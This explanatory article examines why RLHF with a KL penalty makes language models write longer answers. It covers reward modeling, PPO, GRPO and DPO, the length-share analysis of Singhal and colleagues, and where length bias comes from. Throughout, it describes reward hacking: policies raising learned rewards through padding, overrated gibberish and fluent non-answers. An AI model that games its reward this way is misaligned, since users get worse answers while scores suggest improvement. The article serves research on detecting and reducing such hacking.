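# Response length growth in RLHF with a KL penalty

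## What is the KL penalty in RLHF meant to prevent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Models trained this way also tend to write longer answers, and in several experiments most of the measured gain came from the added length.

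To limit drift, the RLHF training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's behavior moves away from that of a trusted earlier model. It is called the KL penalty because researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Answers get longer even with the penalty in place, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted from the penalty.

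### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers further train a model, already trained on a large body of text, on examples of good answers. Later training starts from the resulting SFT model, which is usually also the reference model, the fixed model from which the KL penalty measures distance.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then had labelers read a Reddit post and pick the better of two summaries. They released almost 65,000 of these comparisons and trained a reward model on them. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score.

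The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with r standing for the score, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores one point higher than the other answer, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. The training data doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so any feature that tends to accompany winning answers can raise the score.

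### Training against the reward

The last phase is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs another network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn. PPO makes tokens more probable when they lead to more reward than predicted, and less probable when they lead to less. It also clips its updates to discourage large changes in a single step, but the clipping compares the policy only with its own recent version, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with a fixed model.

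*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and the algorithm standardizes each answer's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes answers that score above the group's mean more probable. GRPO keeps the KL term but adds it to the training loss, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward.

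Either way, the quantity to maximize is

average reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

For each answer the policy writes, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer divided by the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's answers, measured in nats. An answer that the policy is ten times as likely to give as the reference model has a log ratio of about 2.3. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the coefficient beta. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the penalty applies to every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

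### What the best possible policy looks like

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy is the reference model, tilted toward answers with high reward. The proof takes two lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out. Call the tilted distribution T. For any policy q, the objective for a given prompt works out to −beta × KL(q ‖ T) + beta × log Z(x). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is never above zero and reaches zero only when q equals T.

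Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a concise one, a padded version of it, and a string of gibberish that the reward model badly overrates. The rewards and reference probabilities below are made up, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, beta = 1 | Best policy, beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1 | 70% | 46% | 3% |
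| Padded | 2 | 30% | 54% | 63% |
| Gibberish | 5 | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 34% |

At beta = 1, the three weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.30 × e² = 2.22 and 0.000001 × e⁵ = 0.00015, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages. At beta = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so the gibberish has a multiplier of e²⁰, about 485 million, which is enough to offset its one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. The divergence from the reference model is 0.12 nats at beta = 1 and 4.7 nats at beta = 0.25.

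Unlike the gibberish, the padded answer already becomes more likely than the concise one at beta = 1, with only a small KL penalty, because the reference model produced it fairly often to begin with.

At the optimum, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by exp(1/beta), which is 2.7 at beta = 1 and 55 at beta = 0.25. As beta approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model could produce at all, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving beta.

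Two other common methods relate to the same objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-n does not train the policy further. It samples n answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. It also trades reward against distance from the original model, and Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 nats for n = 8.

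### The two stated purposes

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", where it would give nearly the same high-scoring answer every time, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

The KL penalty encourages the policy to produce outputs that are both varied and plausible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, plus the average log probability that the reference model gives to those choices. In planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL term, and that including the term preserved some diversity but lowered training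 accuracy.

How much variety survives depends on beta, though. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at the low values of beta in common use, the optimal policy itself tends to put most of its probability in one place, so even an algorithm that solved the objective perfectly would still collapse. The penalty therefore preserves variety only when it is fairly strong relative to the differences in reward.

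The penalty's second purpose, which matters more for length, is to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model has limited capacity and has seen a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of texts, so its scores may be unreliable elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies at a range of betas against an early reward model and asking labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. Samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 are long and near-gibberish, with spellings like "postponees" and endings like "pls halp", although Stiennon and colleagues note that the rough gist of each post survives.

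### Reward hacking, with and without gibberish

The KL penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stays flat or falls. A reward model's scores can be badly wrong when nothing keeps the search near ordinary text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) left out the KL penalty and found nonsense strings that a top-ranked reward model scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5.

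In other cases, every sentence can be fluent and on topic even though the response doesn't answer the question. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives an example from ordinary PPO training, in which a user wanted a price comparison between the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The response discusses Caribbean travel at length but never gives the comparison.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe two explanations for reward hacking that fit these cases fairly well. The policy may produce text outside the range on which the reward model is reliable, or the reward model may have learned a spurious correlation that can mislead it even on normal text. The second purpose of the KL penalty addresses the first problem but helps much less with the second, and the paper notes that the KL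 term alone has proved inadequate to prevent reward hacking.

Length is the feature usually suspected in a correlation of this kind. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes answers from before and after PPO training with a KL penalty. One question, from WebGPT, a dataset of questions with human preferences between answers, asks why adults don't roll off the bed. Before training, the model answered in one sentence of about 30 words, crediting "muscle memory". Afterwards it took seven sentences and about 175 words. The new answer opens with nearly the same point ("muscle control and awareness"), then discusses discomfort, the danger of falling and medical conditions, and ends by saying it is "mostly a matter of choice and comfort", which undercuts the opening. The text is readable throughout, and nothing in it would seem to a reader out of place coming from the reference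 model.

However, longer responses are not always worse. Another question in the same set asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but added an unrequested paragraph of explanation. Counting words does not distinguish the corrected answer from the padding.

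### Length growth and length share

Length growth is the increase in average answer length from the reference model to the trained policy. It is easy to confuse with length share, the fraction of the reward gain that disappears when answers of similar length are compared. To estimate length share, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket, and averaged those rises, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. Dividing this average by the total reward gain gives the fraction that length does not explain, and subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the length share.

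Length growth and the length share of the reward gain need not move together. In a hypothetical training run, answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens and the reward rises by 1.0, of which 0.2 remains within length buckets, so the length share is 80%. With a higher beta, answers might grow only to 120 tokens and the reward might rise by 0.3, of which 0.06 remains within buckets. Length growth would then be four fifths smaller, but the length share would still be 80%.

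## How much of the reward gain comes from longer answers?

Singhal and colleagues, in the central study of this question, found that longer answers accounted for 98% of the reward gain on one dataset, 73% on another and 47% on a third. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, summarizes this as length explaining most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF, which is true for two of the three datasets. It also notes that all the evidence comes from chat models, and the original experiments were small by current standards.

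### The three training runs

Singhal and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-7B and ran the whole RLHF process on three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. The experiments used 100,000 of these pairs. RLCD has 40,000 comparisons from conversations with an assistant, and no person chose between the answers. A model wrote both, and the one it wrote after an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the loser.

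For each dataset, they trained a separate reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They then sampled answers to 500 held-out questions from the SFT model and from the trained policy, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

Average answer length grew on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The 256-token limit probably hides some of the growth. The Stack average after training is right at that limit, so nearly all of those answers must have been cut off, and two of the three samples in the paper's appendix break off mid-sentence. The WebGPT policy trained on answers of at most 156 tokens and averaged 230 once it could write 256, so many of its answers probably hit the limit too.

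### Splitting the gain in two

Two made-up buckets are enough to show how Singhal and colleagues calculated the length share. Suppose each model writes 100 answers:

| Bucket | SFT answers | Their average reward | Policy answers | Their average reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 0.0 | 30 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Long | 10 | 1.0 | 70 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.83 | +0.73 |

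Across the two models, the short bucket holds 120 answers and the long bucket holds 80. Weighting each bucket's reward change by its number of answers gives (120 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.16. This is the non-length reward gain, the improvement that remains among answers of similar length. It is 0.16 / 0.73 = 22% of the total gain, so the length share is 78%.

The other 0.57 comes from the 60 in every hundred answers that moved from the short bucket to the long one. A long answer scored 1.0 more than a short one before training and 0.9 more afterwards, which averages to 0.95, and 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The two parts add up exactly to the total gain if both models contribute the same number of answers and every bucket contains some from each.

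The same calculation on the real answers gave these results:

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length part of the total | Length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 72.8% |

Each dataset's reward model has its own scale, so only the percentages are comparable between rows. Singhal and colleagues write that length accounts for 70% to 90% of the reward gain for WebGPT and RLCD, but the figure for WebGPT in their table is 98%.

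### Weak points of the bucket analysis

The 98% figure for WebGPT is based on a limited comparison. Singhal and colleagues note that the SFT model's answers and the policy's answers overlap little in length on WebGPT and Stack. A length bucket is usable only if it contains answers from both models, so the comparison pairs some of the SFT model's longest answers with some of the policy's shortest, which aren't typical of either model. They therefore also analyzed runs with a stronger KL penalty, in which length accounted for 85% of the reward gain on WebGPT and 81% on RLCD. The 85% is a more reliable estimate for WebGPT than the 98%, and length still accounts for most of the gain in both settings.

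Another difficulty is that each bucket mixes answers to different questions. A reward model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so its training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The total gain avoids this problem because both models answer the same 500 questions. But in a bucket of long answers, the SFT answers may come mainly from questions that call for a long answer, while the policy answers come from questions of every kind. If the reward model scores some kinds of question higher than others, this mismatch also changes the reward difference within the bucket, in a direction that is hard to know.

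The total reward gains are also less precise than the table suggests. Singhal and colleagues list average rewards elsewhere in the paper that imply gains of 0.70 on WebGPT, 0.69 on Stack and 1.1 on RLCD, rather than 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. If the gains not due to length are kept the same, length would account for 97% of the total on WebGPT and 77% on RLCD, close to the original figures, but only about 30% on Stack.

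The SFT model already averaged 203 tokens on Stack, only about 50 below the limit, so longer answers could not add much to the reward. Singhal and colleagues think this is the likely reason for length's low share of the gain on Stack, and add that technical questions may depend more on other features. Without the limit, the policy might have gained more through length, and length's share might have been closer to its share on the other two datasets.

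Longer answers can also be better ones, so even a perfectly measured length share would not equal the share of the gain that is worthless. If a policy learns to include a step that the SFT model left out, its answers get longer and better, and the bucket analysis counts the improvement under length. It would probably do the same with most of the gain on the magnet question, where the longer answer was also the correct one. Conversely, a gain within a bucket could come from a confident tone or a numbered list that the reward model happens to score highly. The analysis shows how the score went up, but we need other evidence to determine whether the answers improved.

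### Training on length alone

If longer answers explain most of the gain, a reward that measures only length should do nearly as well as the learned one. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1. The score falls linearly on either side, reaching 0 for an empty answer or one twice the target length. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and one of 118 tokens scores 0.76, regardless of content. Training still included the KL penalty.

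A further comparison involved no training, only keeping the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model for each question. AlpacaFarm, which uses 12 simulated annotators based on OpenAI models, then compared the answers from each method with ordinary answers from the SFT model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Dataset | PPO with the learned reward | PPO with the length reward | Longest of 8 |
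|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

All of these differ significantly from 50% except the longest-of-8 results on WebGPT and RLCD. The two versions of PPO are within two points of each other on every dataset. With 500 questions, the standard error of each win rate is about 2.2 points, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a difference. The experiment could also easily have missed a real advantage of three or four points for the learned reward.

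The simulated annotators may favor long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so both policies could be winning just because their answers are longer. But a simple preference for length doesn't fit the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-8 answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length, yet they won only about half the time. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of the time with 18 extra tokens, while the policy trained on the learned reward won 58% of the time with 130 extra tokens.

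So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages repetition and other unnatural padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Removing the penalty lowered the length reward's win rates on those two datasets, which is consistent with their explanation.

People also tend to prefer more detail, at least when the writer is a strong model. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had people compare GPT-4's standard answers with answers it was asked to make concise or detailed. The detailed answers beat the standard ones 62% of the time, and the concise answers did so 11% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 66% and 16%. GPT-4's added detail was probably mostly accurate, though, while a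 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may not have had much accurate detail to add.

The length-only experiment is mainly a reason to be cautious about win rates. A policy that beats its SFT model 58% of the time may have learned a good deal about what people want, but the win rate can't show this, because a policy whose reward ignores the content of the answer wins about as often. The two policies may still differ in quality, since the table compares each with the SFT model rather than with each other, and they may win on different questions.

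### Larger models

Singhal and colleagues tested whether their results would carry over to other setups. Reward models with 13 billion parameters predicted preferences only slightly better than those with 7 billion, so the researchers doubted that size was the main obstacle. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Later work mostly compares benchmark scores instead of splitting up the reward gain, so it gives less direct evidence of how much of the gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They took TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4's, with GPT-4 as the judge. The usual version of this test doesn't control the length of GPT-4's answers. In their version, GPT-4 wrote answers in five length ranges, each 200 words wide, and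 the judge compared every TÜLU answer with one from the same range.

DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary win rate by 4.7 points and its length-matched win rate by 3.2, so about 68% of the gain remained after matching for length. The gains were 6.5 and 5.1 points (79%) with 13 billion parameters, and 8.3 and 7.0 points (84%) with 70 billion. On this measure, length accounts for between a sixth and a third of the improvement, far less than on WebGPT or RLCD, and its share shrinks as the models get larger.

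The percentages may be too favorable to DPO. The 7-billion model's answers grew from 204 to 283 words on average, and both averages fall in the same length range, so DPO's answers could still benefit from being longer. The two versions of the test also use different GPT-4 answers, so a point in one is not quite equal to a point in the other. Finally, the test measures win rate rather than reward. DPO might have raised the score it was implicitly maximizing mostly through length, while the judge responded to other changes.

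### Gains without the length

More recent experiments compare runs in which length grew freely with runs in which it was held back, which the bucket analysis can't do. Li, Lou and colleagues (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on human chat prompts using GRPO, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. In a second set of runs, they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the others in its group.

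They scored the results on Arena-Hard, without adjusting for length, and on AlpacaEval, using the length-controlled win rate. This rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the comparison answers. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
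| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, rewards rescaled by length | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, rewards rescaled by length | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard, but its length-controlled win rate fell by 6 points, as one would expect if it had mostly learned to write more. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on both benchmarks, so at least some of its gain came from something other than longer answers.

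The rescaled runs matched or beat ordinary GRPO everywhere while keeping answers close to their original length. A high length share therefore shows how a particular run raised its reward, but not much about what the run could have achieved by other means. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues worried that PPO struggles to improve the reward without adding length, and in their experiments every attempt to restrain length during PPO ended with a lower reward. With newer models and a newer reward model, most of the improvement on these benchmarks seems achievable without the extra text.

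A production model from the Russian company T-Tech also improved without giving longer answers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) started with an SFT version of Qwen3-8B that scored 74.9 on a Russian edition of Arena-Hard with answers of 1,388 tokens. DPO raised the score to 85.1 and the length to 2,064 tokens. GRPO with a length penalty and a higher KL coefficient reached 86.0 with only 1,220 tokens. When they ran GRPO on the reward model's score alone, the model learned to ask itself extra questions and answer them. The length-penalized GRPO run differed from the DPO run in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but it shows that a gain of this size did not require longer answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) likewise reports that length can rise quickly during RLHF, and that a length control cut verbosity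 by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

In one experiment, the longer answers were clearly worse. The reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell expert answers from the policy's. Average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the discriminator was fixed, but only from 553 to 648 when it kept learning during training. The policy with the shorter answers won 84% of direct comparisons. A similar pair of runs that started from an instruction-tuned model nearly tied, at 53%, so the starting point seems to matter a good deal.

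### When longer answers are better

Other results suggest that extra length is not always padding. *GIFT* (2025) compares a new training method of that name with GRPO, dividing the reward by the square root of the answer's length to offset the reward model's length bias. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GIFT's answers were longer, averaging 4,291 tokens against GRPO's 2,203, but it also had a higher length-controlled win rate (48.8% against 35.3%), a measure meant to remove the advantage of longer answers. With 32 billion parameters, GIFT again had longer answers (3,327 tokens against 2,369) and a higher win rate (61.4% against 53.1%).

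Earlier work also found large gains on length-controlled measures. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that three rounds of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.2% for the SFT model to 33.1%, and that PPO raised it to 28.8%. Improvements this large would be surprising if nearly all of the reward gain in those runs had come from length, as it did on WebGPT.

Better reward models may be part of the explanation. *PIKA* (2025) scored five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the longest candidate came first for 30.8% of the prompts. Chance would give 20%, so a mild preference for length remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a length correction for newer reward models from Skywork and AllenAI, which their developers had already trained to be free of length bias. The correction changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10%, but the change reached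 20% for long answers in an AllenAI model.

Even a mild preference for longer answers can have a large effect after a policy has trained on it for hundreds of steps. Li and colleagues also used a Skywork reward model, and their policy's answers still doubled in length. The correlation between a reward model's scores and length on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicts how much length will grow in training.

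How much the reward rises with length also depends on what the reward measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which the reward comes from a checklist instead of a single preference score. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across 4,000 answers from eight stages of training, longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, such as a particular fact or warning, but length was essentially unrelated to success on items that require something to be absent. These are correlations. Some of the added text presumably supplied what the checklist required, but each additional claim also brought some risk of error.

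When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness and ran PPO against it, answers did not get longer, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest reply. But the outputs eventually started to look strange, so the policy was apparently exploiting something other than length.

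## Where does the reward for length come from?

When people compare two answers, they choose the longer one slightly more often than chance. Reward models trained on these choices often favor length much more strongly, and the policy is trained against the reward model. Much of the reward for length therefore seems to arise when the reward model learns from the data.

### The tilt in the data

A simple measure of length bias in preference data is how often the longer answer in a pair is labeled as better. Singhal and colleagues found that this happens 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, where chance would give 50%. Only the WebGPT labels come from people comparing answers for a study, and the RLCD figure may mostly reflect the model writing less when told to be unhelpful.

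Preferred answers are also slightly longer on average in two datasets with human labels, as *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports. In HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with medians of 57 and 51. The standard deviation in both groups is about 74 tokens, so the two distributions overlap almost completely. In the Reddit summaries, preferred answers average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

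A tilt this small can still produce a large reward. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 points for every token. If two answers differ by 20 tokens, the longer one scores 0.1 points more, which gives it a predicted win rate of 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry formula. An advantage that small is hard to notice in a dataset. But a policy that lengthens its answers by 130 tokens, as the WebGPT policy did, gains 0.65 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 66%. If few of the judged pairs differed by that much, the reward model is extrapolating, because the data contains little evidence about whether people would want the extra 130 tokens.

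Trained policies write longer answers than those in their training data. When Park and colleagues used DPO to train models on HH and the Reddit summaries, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, far longer than either the preferred or the rejected answers in the data.

### From weak signal to strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's scores follow length by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating length with reward within each set. This avoids a weakness of their bucket analysis, which mixed answers to different questions. The table gives the average correlation, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won, and the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

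| Dataset | Longer answer won | Reward model ranked correctly | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. This can happen because the correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes along with length, not how much reward each token adds. A reward model that had learned only a slight preference for longer answers would have a correlation of 1. The WebGPT reward model learned little, ranking only 61.5% of pairs correctly, and much of what it learned was a preference for length. Always choosing the longer answer achieves about half of the reward model's improvement over chance on WebGPT and Stack, and somewhat less than half on RLCD.

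The datasets also rank in the same order by correlation as by length share, with WebGPT highest and Stack lowest. Three datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but we would expect this order if policies lengthen their answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher.

### Which pairs the reward model learns from

To study how the reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues then trained each one for five passes through its data. After every pass except the first, they recorded the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, which they call the model's confidence in the pair. Confidence is positive when the preferred answer scores higher, negative when the rejected answer scores higher, and near zero when the two scores are close.

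For most pairs, the average confidence was close to zero and changed little from pass to pass, so the models had trouble learning from most of their data. The researchers grouped the pairs by average confidence and applied the always-longer rule to each group. The rule's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. In most pairs that a model ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer had won. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer above the shorter one that won. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

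One proposed explanation is that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, has a disproportionate effect on training, while the reasons behind most human choices are too subtle for the model to pick up. Grouping the pairs by confidence doesn't prove this, because any reward model whose scores depend heavily on length will be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, whatever caused the dependence. Training without the low-confidence pairs provides somewhat better evidence. The pattern persisted, so the remaining pairs were enough to produce it.

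The labels' bias toward longer answers can't fully explain the reward for length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data to remove that bias, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model may have learned to score detailed answers higher, and detail usually takes more words.

### Comparing people and reward models on the same texts

A correlation between reward and length could reflect a reward for useful content rather than for length itself. To separate the two, researchers need cases in which the shorter text is better or only the length changes.

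In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. Across all edits, people chose the improved summary 84.1% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so 82.8% of the time. For edits that made the summary shorter, the figures were 76.4% and 62.6%. The rate fell by about 8 points for people and 20 for the reward model, which seems to have learned people's slight reluctance to accept shorter summaries and exaggerated it.

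Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the length of answers while trying to keep their content fixed. They argue that length and content vary together in ordinary data, so comparing natural answers can't isolate the effect of length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write longer and shorter versions of the answers by adding or removing filler, repeating or pruning sentences, and paraphrasing. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47%) were biased.

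The rate for preference data in general is probably lower, since the sample contained only pairs in which the longer answer had won. The automatic check for meaning may also have missed content lost in some shortened versions. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues ran a simpler test that did not depend on rewriting. They used pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and selected those in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH chose the longer answer in 75% of these pairs.

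### Do people want longer answers for good reason?

People's tendency to prefer longer answers has two plausible explanations. Longer answers may contain more of what people need, in which case the preference is sensible. Or people may use length as a shortcut, because it is easier to see that an answer looks thorough than to judge whether it is correct and complete. Padding an answer without adding information should make people like it more only if the second explanation is right.

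#### Length as a sign of completeness

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how scores can correlate strongly with length even when judges don't prefer longer answers. Six judges graded answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, about as high as in the reward models of Singhal and colleagues. But longer answers had no advantage when comparing writers. One family of AI models wrote answers of about 230 characters and another wrote about 520, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a question, the answers that covered more of the rubric were both longer and better, but writers with a wordier style did not cover more of it.

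The 0.72 on WebGPT therefore doesn't prove bias by itself, and the tests with shortening edits and rewritten answers are stronger evidence. The comparison is also imperfect because a judge with a rubric is given the criteria, while a reward model has to infer them from people's choices.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right length for a summary depends on how much conciseness a reader would give up for coverage, so a longer summary can be the better choice. When labelers rated summaries on several qualities, the policy trained on human feedback beat the supervised models on all of them, most clearly on coverage.

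For some prompts, people reliably favor the longer response. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that two methods of removing length bias from reward models more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts. The methods evidently removed some useful information about what people wanted.

Rewards that involve no human comparisons can favor length in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that in the rubric-based training described earlier, longer answers satisfied more of the items that require an answer to include something, and that those items carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight.

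#### What people choose when the content stays the same

Hu and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its standard ones, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations because the detailed answers also contained more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o make an answer to each one wordier, then rewrite the wordy version back into a plain one. Both texts were therefore GPT-4o rewrites and differed mainly in verbosity. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

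The models favored the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The researchers ran the same kind of test for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across all five features, exaggerating a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a reward model (+0.36). The gap between the reward models' choices and people's was substantial for length, but smaller than for jargon and vagueness.

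This supports the view that people mostly want the content that tends to come with length, and that reward models fail to separate the two, but the evidence has gaps. The averages cover five features, and length is only one of them. The rewriting also didn't hold content perfectly constant. In the paper's own example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one in heavier prose, with new information about 30 minutes of daily jogging and lower cortisol. Participants also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them read more carefully than labelers who work through hundreds of pairs. Kim and colleagues, citing work from 2023, write that human annotators often prefer longer responses even when the content is the same.

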